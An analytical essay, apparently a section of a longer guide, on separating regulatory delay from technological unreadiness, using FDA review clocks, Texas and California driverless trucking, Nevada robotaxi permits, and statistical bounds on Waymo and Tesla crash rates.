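Applications elsewhere are also evidence. Tesla applied in the Netherlands and in Nevada, which approved it in August 2026 to carry paying passengers in driverless cars, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). So Tesla does file when it expects to succeed. That is equally consistent with California's rules putting Tesla off and with its car being ready for some roads but not others. Complaints to investors or reporters are very weak evidence, because they are easy to make and don't commit the firm to anything. The evidence that regulation discouraged Tesla is thin before 2025 and arguable afterwards.

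### Regulator days and applicant days

The total time after a firm applies can mislead because the file passes back and forth between the firm and the agency. The agency is responsible only for the days it has the file, so a firm that quotes the total is also blaming the agency for the firm's own days.

The FDA routinely makes this division when it reviews medical devices. Most medical AI in the United States goes through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA normally tells the applicant by about day 60 whether the open questions are minor. If they are not, it requests additional information and stops its review clock. The applicant has up to 180 days to reply, after which the FDA treats the application as withdrawn.

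Under its agreement with device makers for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the FDA aims to decide 95% of these applications within 90 regulator days, which it calls FDA days. The FDA and the industry also share a goal for the average total time, including applicant days, which falls to 112 calendar days by the end of the agreement. If a review took all 90 FDA days, the applicant would have 22 days to answer questions before the total passed 112. The agency's regular performance reports give the average FDA days, industry days and total days for each type of application, so readers can compare a firm's complaint with the typical case.

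Suppose that a firm applies for clearance of software that reads chest scans. It tells investors to expect a decision in 180 days, allowing 90 for the FDA and 90 for its own replies. The decision comes on day 270, and the firm says that the FDA took nine months. The file shows this:

| Stage | Who had the file | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First review, ending in a request for more data | FDA | 60 |
| Preparing the reply | Firm | 140 |
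| Second review, ending in clearance | FDA | 70 |
| Total | | 270 |

The FDA had the file for 130 days, 48% of the total. The process took 90 days longer than the firm had forecast. The FDA ran 40 days over its goal, and the firm took 50 days longer to reply than it had planned. By this count, the FDA accounts for 44% of the delay.

The count shows who had the file, but that party did not always cause the wait. If the FDA had asked for a study that its published guidance never mentioned, the agency would be largely responsible for the firm's extra 50 days. The firm might be responsible for the FDA's extra 40 days if its reply was disorganised. The agency could be responsible for anything from none of the 90 days to all of them, depending on what is in the letters. An investigator should ask to see the FDA's request for additional information as well as the dates, and compare it with the guidance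 in force when the firm applied.

The clock also leaves out some time at the start. FDA days begin only when the agency has received an application complete enough to accept, so neither column includes the weeks a firm spends repairing a rejected file. Both columns also omit time spent on meetings with the agency before filing. These can take months, and a firm may fairly complain about them if the agency was slow to give a date.

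In California it is harder to tell how much of a delay is due to the regulator and how much to the applicant. When Tesla asked how long decisions would take, the DMV replied that it reviews applications case by case and sets no fixed timeline. An applicant therefore has no official target against which to measure a delay, and would have to keep its own log of when it filed, when the DMV asked questions and when it answered them.

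Even a correct split of the review time measures only the delay to the review, and the launch may have been delayed by less. If insurers in the example had not agreed to pay until day 250, hospitals would have waited until then anyway, and the agency's 40 extra days would have delayed the launch by only 20.

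## Comparing places where the rules differ

A permit file covers one agency in one place. Tesla's file in California showed that the company had not applied for driverless permits, but it could not show what Tesla would have done if the state had required none. A place with looser rules can give better evidence of that. If a rule is the main thing holding a product back, the product should appear early and in large numbers where that rule does not apply. If it is late there too, something else is holding it back.

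Where a product needs no approval, the approval date A drops out of the launch formula, L = max(T, A, C). The launch date there is therefore a rough estimate of when the product would have launched elsewhere without the approval requirement, and it does not depend on the firm's own forecasts.

### The difference-in-differences formula

A loose state and a strict one may also differ in population, weather and wealth, so economists prefer to compare changes. They take the change in a place that loosened its rule and subtract the change over the same period in a place that did not. This method is called difference-in-differences:

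effect of loosening = (loose place after − loose place before) − (strict place after − strict place before)

In symbols, let Y be the outcome, such as the number of driverless cars in service, and let 1 and 2 stand for the periods before and after the change:

D = (Y_loose,2 − Y_loose,1) − (Y_strict,2 − Y_strict,1).

Suppose one state loosens its rule and its fleet grows from 20 cars to 120, while the fleet in a neighbouring state with the old rule grows from 10 to 70. The estimated effect of the looser rule is the difference in growth, 100 − 60 = 40 cars. Looking only at the first state would give an estimate of 100.

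The estimate is right only if the first state would also have gained 60 cars had it kept its rule. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe it directly, so they usually check whether the number of cars changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. That check is weak for a new product, because both states have zero cars until the product works.

The change in one place must also not affect the other. If a firm moves ten driverless cars from the strict state to the loose one, the loose state gains ten and the strict state loses ten. The formula then gives an effect of 20 cars, although the country has no more driverless cars than before.

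### Driverless trucks in Texas

Texas and California regulated driverless trucks differently. A 2017 Texas law allows a vehicle to drive with nobody inside if it can obey traffic law, carries insurance and a recording device, and meets federal standards. The law also stops cities from adding their own rules. Texas did not require state authorisation for commercial services until 2026. California effectively banned heavy autonomous trucks until April 2026.

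If state law had been the main obstacle, driverless freight should have appeared in Texas soon after 2017. Regular highway service began there only in spring 2025, when Aurora started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. In December 2021, TuSimple sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona, another permissive state, with nobody aboard, but it never turned the run into a regular service. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups.

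Aurora postponed its planned launch from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, and then to April 2025. It cited two causes other than Texas rules. It put the first delay down partly to the supply of trucks with the backup steering and braking that a driverless system needs, and in October 2024 it told investors that it needed more time to finish validating the system.

The formula needs only a count of firms running regular driverless freight on public highways:

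| Date | Texas | California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the Texas law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Up to the end of 2024, the estimated effect of the Texas law on regular freight is zero. The law did bring testing, which California forbade, but California's ban did not deprive the state of any freight service that Texas already had. From 2025, the estimated effect is one firm running regular freight. By then a truck was ready for at least one route, and California's ban had probably begun to prevent regular service there.

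Aurora launched in Texas about a year before California lifted its ban, so the ban delayed commercial freight in California by about a year at most, assuming the trucks would not have been ready for California's roads sooner than for Texas's. This limit would be too low if the ban also slowed development, for example by keeping test trucks off highways near the engineers' offices. It also excludes any further delay from the test mileage that California now requires.

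Whether Aurora launched driverless trucking in spring 2025 depends on what counts as driverless. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker, Paccar, which cited prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer would not drive and that it did not think the truck needed one to be safe. No regulator had asked for the observer. An investigator who counts only empty cabs would give Aurora a later launch date, and the extra delay would be due to a supplier's caution.

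By late 2026, the service was growing from a small base. Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton, which is about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year at roughly 100,000 miles each. In July Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks with the manufacturer International, using cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. The engineering firm Roush was aiming for a production rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500. These plans and orders are better evidence of Aurora's expectations than of how many trucks are on the road.

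*Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that some trucks in Texas were running without a backup driver by October. That month, *Autonomous notes* (FleetOwner, 2026) reported that Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas.

Kodiak had hauled sand without drivers in the West Texas oilfields since about the start of 2025, largely on private roads. In September 2026 it chose Dallas–Houston as its first long-haul driverless route and said its trucks could complete runs from Lancaster, near Dallas, to Houston without intervention, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). Aurora had started driverless runs on the same highway more than a year earlier, so Texas law can't explain the gap between the two firms.

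### A federal rule that Texas could not relax

One rule did get in Aurora's way in Texas. Federal regulations require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A truck with no one aboard can't do that. Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to let them use flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency granted Aurora a waiver.

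This complaint passes most of the tests for a specific claim because it identifies a rule, an agency and a refusal. It is less clear how much delay the rule caused, since Aurora launched in Texas while the refusal still stood. After the observers returned, they could put out the triangles themselves, which made the rule easy to meet.

The cost would have risen once the cabs were empty and the routes longer. A person driving at 60 mph covers ten miles in ten minutes, so a firm would need someone posted about every 20 miles. That is about a dozen people at any hour for the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, and more for each new route. A firm with one route might pay for this or send a car behind each truck, but a firm trying to cover the country probably could not. The rule was therefore a weak explanation for the date of the first launch, though it would have been a good one for slow expansion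 if the agency had not relented.

### Robotaxi permits in Nevada

A regulator may also allow a service but cap its size. Permit utilisation, the number of units deployed divided by the number permitted, is a quick test of whether the cap matters. A firm that has filled its cap would probably deploy more if the regulator raised it, while a firm using 3% of its cap has some other reason for not deploying more.

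In January 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis would reach seven more metropolitan areas, including Las Vegas, by the end of June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that this timetable already looked unlikely to hold by April. Tesla applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority on 5 June, 25 days before its deadline. Unless Tesla had reason to expect a decision in that time, the authority is not to blame for the missed date.

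Tesla asked Nevada to allow up to 5,000 robotaxis in its first 12 months, with access to two airports (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). An interim order of 27 July allowed ten, confined to the Las Vegas Strip corridor. It kept passenger trips off roads with limits above 45 mph, barred pick-ups within a quarter of a mile of Harry Reid International Airport and required "appropriate human supervision". A spokesperson for the Nevada authority said ten was an interim number pending a hearing (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). On 20 August, 76 days after Tesla applied, the authority approved up to 5,000 cars for Tesla and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, the company behind Uber's service.

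To judge these caps, an investigator needs the size of Tesla's fleet. On Tesla's earnings call in July, an analyst at Wells Fargo asked why the robotaxi fleet was still "in the dozens". That description can be checked against mileage. Tesla said at the time that customers had travelled 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car. By the end of September, its total driverless mileage was close to 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). The increase of about 1.6 million miles over ten weeks comes to 23,000 miles a day, which would take about 150 cars if each drove 150 miles a day. This estimate is rough because the two totals may not count the same miles. The mileage was also growing by at least 10% a week, so the fleet at the end of September was larger than this average.

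| Permit | Cap | Cars to compare with the cap | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, since July 2026 | 100 | About 50 in service | About 50% |
| Tesla, interim order | 10 | None carrying paying passengers by 19 August | 0% |
| Tesla, full approval | 5,000 | About 150, its estimated fleet in all cities | 3% |
| Tesla, full approval | 5,000 | 2,500, Tesla's hope for the first year | 50% |

The interim cap of ten cars could easily have limited Tesla. With 150 cars to share among its cities, Tesla might have wanted 30 in Las Vegas. Raising the cap to 30 would then have put 20 more cars on the road, and raising it further to 5,000 would have added none. But the interim cap had little time to matter, because it lasted 24 days and Tesla had not announced a start date by the day before the hearing.

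Tesla did not expect to fill the larger cap. At the hearing, its Cybercab chief engineer, Eric Early, called 5,000 "a ceiling" and did not expect to deploy that many within a year, adding that "it's not the technology" (Dnistran, *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*). He said Tesla would be very happy with up to 2,500. The obstacle he had in mind can't have been the cap, and it wasn't the supply of cars either, since 5,000 is about 1% of what Tesla built in the second quarter (Tesla, *Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

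A firm that runs fewer cars than its permit allows may still be held back by other conditions in the permit. The approved area includes Harry Reid airport, but the companies need separate permission from the county's aviation department to serve it. Las Vegas had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, so a robotaxi firm may care more about airport trips than about permission for another thousand cars. Without airport access, it could keep its fleet small even though the cap allows more cars.

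It is unclear whether Tesla had started paid rides in Las Vegas by early December. Its July update listed the city as "Preparations Underway". After the August approval, Tesla still had to meet vehicle inspection and insurance requirements and file its fares before the authority would issue the permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry. Tesla must start within 120 days of getting the permit. Even if the authority had issued it on the day of the vote, the deadline would be 18 December, so Tesla would not be in breach if it had not started by early December.

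Other firms started service sooner. Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas on 14 September, 25 days after the same vote (Herger 2026, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). Uber's partner Motional began fully driverless rides there in early December (Broderick 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Waymo's start shows that a prepared firm could meet the authority's remaining conditions in under a month. If Tesla takes much longer, an investigator should look at Tesla's preparations before blaming the authority.

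### Tesla where the rules are loose

On the July call, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said that the regulatory situation differed from city to city and that Tesla was expanding one city at a time to comply in each.

Texas is a good place to test this, because its cities can't regulate driverless vehicles. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 but reached Dallas and Houston only in April 2026. In July it was still serving only outlying parts of Houston, and Reuters reporters who tried the service in Dallas and Houston found long waits and sometimes no cars. City rules can't explain this, although airport access and training for local fire crews may still vary. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, gave a more convincing reason on the same call, saying the company wanted to fix software and operational problems with a small fleet before expanding.

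The date for unsupervised driving in customers' own cars has also moved. In April 2026 Musk guessed the fourth quarter, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026). In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said it would come with version 15 of the software, "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

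No rule explains the delay from late 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. In April Musk mentioned complex intersections, bad road markings, weather and planned software changes that would make the system considerably safer. He also said that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation", according to a transcript on Equibles. These reasons concern the system's capabilities and the work of checking them. The cars have steering wheels and pedals, so Tesla needs no federal exemption to add the software. If California's permits or Europe's approval process were the obstacle, Tesla could release the software in Texas first, and Musk had proposed releasing it one area at a time. Fear of lawsuits or a federal recall may add to the company's caution, but Musk did not give either as the reason.

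The Cybercab is a different product, and rules may well delay it. In October Moravy said that Tesla was trying to deliver the first ones to customers by the end of 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Federal standards assume a steering wheel and pedals. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, had sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab met those standards, with answers due on 30 October. If Tesla delivers no Cybercabs by the end of the year, the federal standards will be a plausible cause, but they don't explain the date for software in cars with ordinary controls.

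### What can spoil the comparison

Firms choose where to launch, and states with loose rules often also have wide roads and dry weather. A company that launches in Arizona before Massachusetts may be avoiding snow rather than regulators. Comparing places with similar weather but different rules, or the reverse, can separate the two explanations. Waymo is a useful check because it has charged for driverless rides in California since 2023, even though Texas and Florida required much less. The customers and engineers in San Francisco evidently outweighed the strict rules.

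Federal rules apply in every state, so comparing states, such as Texas and California, would not show the effect of the triangle rule or any other federal rule. Zoox had carried nearly a million passengers in Las Vegas for free in its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, and in July 2026 Nevada allowed it to charge fares. Zoox began charging only on 10 August, after NHTSA granted a federal exemption that covers up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to PBS. The lack of that exemption had held up paid rides, and it would have done so in any state. Comparing countries can reveal the effect of such national rules, as with the delivery drones that flew in Rwanda years before Britain had a comparable service, but countries also differ in many more ways than states do.

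A firm may not recover the cost of launching in a small market, however loose the rules are. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on mapping a city, building a depot and hiring staff, and earns $2 on each ride after running costs. It needs five million rides to recover the money, which takes one year in a city with five million rides a year and ten years in a city with 500,000. If the firm skips the smaller city, its absence is not evidence that the technology fails there. An investigator should compare places where the firm would plausibly make money.

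Finally, a firm may hold back in a loose state to protect its permits in a strict one. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas, where no regulator had told it to stop. A crash in Texas can also hurt a firm elsewhere, since regulators in one state read about accidents in another. A cautious firm may therefore keep its Texas fleet small because it wants approval in California or Europe. Comparing the two places then understates the effect of the strict rules, because they also slow the firm down in Texas. Any firm with a slow launch in Texas could offer this explanation, so it needs evidence too, such as internal safety targets set with a pending application in mind.

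## Using the data that firms must disclose

Comparing places can show that something other than a rule is holding a product back without showing what it is. Tesla's expansion in Texas, for example, could have been slow because its software was not good enough or because the company was more careful than it needed to be. Data that firms must file by law can help distinguish between these explanations, because a product that isn't ready usually fails at a measurable rate.

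To measure the failure rate, an investigator needs the number of failures and the exposure, meaning the miles, flights, patients or uses over which they occurred. The investigator also needs the date and place of each failure, to check whether the two numbers cover the same activity, and the software version, because the firm may have fixed the fault since. For automated vehicles, the data should also show whether a human was supervising, because a supervised car's record partly reflects its driver's actions. Neither of the two main American sources on automated vehicles supplies all of this.

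| Item | Federal crash reports | California's disengagement reports |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Crashes above a threshold | Takeovers by the safety driver |
| Exposure | None | Test miles in California |
| Date | Month and year | Day |
| Place | City and state | Type of road |
| Software version | Yes, but the firm may ask to withhold it | No |
| Human supervision | Yes, with some errors | Yes |

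### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules and took effect on 16 June 2025. The rules differ for automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's supervised software, which leave a human responsible.

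| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
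| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report | None |

The deadlines were tighter in 2021, when firms had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). The 2025 amendment also added the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reports. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than better driving. A firm that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

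Firms may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. For most of a year, Tesla requested confidentiality for every narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla withdrew those requests in May 2026. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that redactions still limit what the public can learn about fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance.

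The largest gap is exposure, meaning how many vehicles a firm runs and how far they drive. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that firms don't have to report either. It adds that a firm whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Tesla's cars transmit data automatically, so comparing its driver-assistance crashes with an older carmaker's can make Tesla look worse than it is.

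The definitions can mislead too. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, describes five robotaxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, yet Tesla reported its system as engaged. The 30-second rule probably explains this. Firms must also report injuries that are only alleged. When a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph in September 2026, a rider alleged having sought medical care, and the crash went into the federal data as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

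Crash reports can still reveal limits in the technology. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, in May 2026 after finding 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow ones. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. If Avride had blamed a regulator for slow growth that spring, the crash reports would have provided a better explanation. Avride replied that its crash rate per mile had fallen steadily, but the federal files don't include the mileage needed to check that.

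### California's mileage and disengagement reports

California has required firms testing self-driving cars to report their yearly test miles and each time the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV warns that it did not design these reports for comparing companies, although miles per takeover can look like a safety score.

Suppose firm A drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and its safety drivers take over 10 times, while firm B drives the same distance in central San Francisco and its drivers take over 100 times. A's figure is 10,000 miles per takeover and B's is 1,000, though B may have the better software. A firm can improve its figure by moving its tests to easier roads. A firm that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have a worse figure than one that tells them to wait, but it may be safer.

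The reports also stop when a product succeeds, because firms don't have to report disengagements in vehicles operating under a deployment permit. These figures therefore never included Waymo's paid driverless rides.

California's new rules, as the DMV described them in February, replace disengagement reports with measures that include police notices of traffic violations, immobilised cars, and braking that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. Firms must also report their miles in both testing and deployment. Anyone will be able to use those miles and the crash reports to calculate a crash rate for the same vehicles in the same state.

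Otherwise, an analyst has to combine sources that don't quite match. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines incidents from several jurisdictions with 23.4 million miles driven in California to get a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The researchers caution against comparing this with the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, since their incidents include near misses and software faults. The number of incidents was almost flat over time and the rate per mile fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant.

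### How much a mileage total can prove

Suppose that failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about

r = 3/n.

The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher, a fleet would have a record this clean less than 5% of the time.

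In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was no worse, its maker would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles without a death, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The 275 million figure depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, at which 224 million miles would be enough.

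Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. Waymo calculates that by the end of June 2026 its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Dividing 841 by 0.82 gives about 1,026 crashes for the human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles. The same calculation works for the airbag-deployment crashes and serious-injury crashes on Waymo's data page. The table uses those rates and RAND's rate for deaths.

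| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Expected from humans in 10 million miles | Expected from humans in 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million | 38 | 1,026 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.6 | 1.9 million | 16 | 435 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 2 | 58 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 0.1 | 3 |

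On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about a tenth of a death over that distance, so a record with no deaths would be almost no evidence of safety. The upper bound on the cars' death rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times RAND's rate for human drivers. Even with no serious injuries, Tesla would need 14 million miles to show that its cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do. But 10 million miles is plenty for comparing injury crashes of all kinds. Human drivers would be expected to have 38, so about 27 or fewer would be good evidence that Tesla's cars injure people less often.

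Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla published no injury count with the 10 million total and did not say whether it includes miles with a human supervising. Earlier figures don't settle whether it does. Tesla had driven about 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. In late October, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) put Waymo's weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's. If Waymo was then driving a little over 4 million miles a week, Tesla was driving about 600,000, and nine weeks at that pace would have brought its total to a little over 7 million. Either faster growth in November or supervised miles could account for the other 3 million.

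Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" when it reported its 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" meant an injury, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be about eight per million miles, twice the human rate in the table. Human drivers would have had about 1.4 injury crashes on average over the same distance, and none about a quarter of the time. The record was consistent with both a very safe car and one somewhat worse than a human driver.

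Kothari gives Waymo's total as over 200 million miles, a figure the company used in August. Waymo's totals for its five largest areas already added up to 271 million miles by the end of June, and at 4 million miles a week the company would have passed 350 million by early December. Two hundred million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above RAND's rate for human drivers.

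The rule for zero events doesn't apply to Waymo, because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but both deaths count in the comparison because human death rates also include people killed in crashes that someone else caused. With two deaths, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n. If those were the only deaths up to June 2026, the bound would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, about double the human rate. Waymo's mileage is therefore too small to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though it is ample for comparing injuries.

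Small totals cause the same problem within a single city. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would be expected to have about 1.2. Human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

If a regulator required proof about deaths, no new firm could provide it in a reasonable time, and a firm that blamed the rule would have a good case. The case is much weaker if the regulator asks for proof about injuries instead. A firm with 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover a million miles in 100 days.

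### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo has published the most thorough comparisons with human drivers. Its researchers count the crashes the company reported to NHTSA that happened with no human driving, whoever was at fault, and divide them by its driverless miles. They compare the result with human drivers' crash rates on surface streets in the same areas. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2024 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues covering 7.1 million miles found that Waymo's rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower than the human benchmark and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The study corrected the human rates for vehicle type, road type and crashes that nobody reports to the police.

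In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the peer-reviewed comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% rarer than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Crashes with injuries were 96% rarer at intersections, 92% rarer where a pedestrian was involved, and 82% rarer for cyclists and for motorcyclists. In Waymo's own update to June 2026, which covers nearly five times the miles, the reductions are 95% for serious injuries, 82% for airbag deployments and 82% for injuries of any kind.

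Critics object, among other things, that the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly answers this, because it counts liability claims instead of the company's crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The study still relied on Waymo's mileage, but Waymo would have had to overstate it about tenfold to account for these gaps.

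The average for human drivers includes old cars without modern safety equipment, which may make it too easy to beat. When the insurance study repeated the comparison with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%. The correction for unreported crashes can also be disputed, because it raises the human crash rate. But few people fail to report a serious injury, and Waymo's advantage in serious-injury crashes is at least as large.

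*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Collision counts miss dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody. For example, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The human benchmark covers surface streets, so it is a poor guide to freeways. Waymo also leaves out places where it has driven too little for a comparison, as Waymo (2025) did with Atlanta and Mountain View. This is statistically sound, but it delays results from new cities, where the cars have had the least practice.

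These objections could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but they probably wouldn't remove it. If Waymo blamed a city's permit rules for keeping it out, its crash record would be a good reason to take the complaint seriously.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla publishes no comparable analysis, so outsiders have had to estimate its crash rate. In early 2026, Electrek calculated that the Austin robotaxis were crashing once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*). It divided 14 crashes by about 800,000 paid miles, an estimate projected from the 700,000 miles the fleet had reached by November (Fortune, 2026). The crash count included some crashes with no passenger aboard, but the mileage covered only paid trips, so the true rate was probably lower.

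The comparison with human drivers was also doubtful, because people seldom report scraping a curb. Most of Tesla's first 17 crashes, between July 2025 and March 2026, were minor, according to the narratives it released. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was usually stationary or creeping forward. In another eight, the Tesla hit something: a chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a parked truck, a fence, a construction barricade or a curb. In the remaining crash, a dog ran into the car's path. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them went to hospital. All 17 cars had a safety monitor aboard.

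Motorhead counted 43 Tesla crashes by the end of September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without. The 24 occurred over nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 crashes per million miles. Dividing all 43 by the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December would give 4.3 per million, but those miles include two months of driving for which the crash reports are missing, and perhaps supervised miles too.

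Tesla's mileage totals suggest that driverless crashes rose because the robotaxis were driving much more. The newsletter had concluded that the cars were becoming less safe, since crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles by late July and passed 1 million in early September. If the total was about half a million at the end of July, the cars had 18 crashes per million miles up to then and about 10 per million in August and September.

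The monthly counts are also uncertain. EVwire reported no robotaxi crashes for June, but the newsletter later counted three. Firms can file reports on minor crashes in the following month, so the first count for any month may be too low.

Motorhead mentions one injury among the 24 driverless crashes. With one event, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 4.7/n, or 2.4 per million miles over 2 million miles, which is below the human rate of 3.8 in the table. Three injuries would raise the bound to 3.9, above the human rate. The human rate also comes from Waymo's cities, and may be higher than the rate in Texas because those cities include dense San Francisco. So the federal data don't prove that Tesla's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but they give no good reason to think that the cars injure people more often.

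The crash narratives are better evidence of what the cars can't do. In four of the five crashes under remote control, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue. Electrek (2026) notes that Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in. A service whose cars need human help every hour is expensive to expand, even if it rarely hurts anyone. Interventions per thousand miles would therefore be more useful than another mileage total for judging whether software or regulation is limiting Tesla's fleet.

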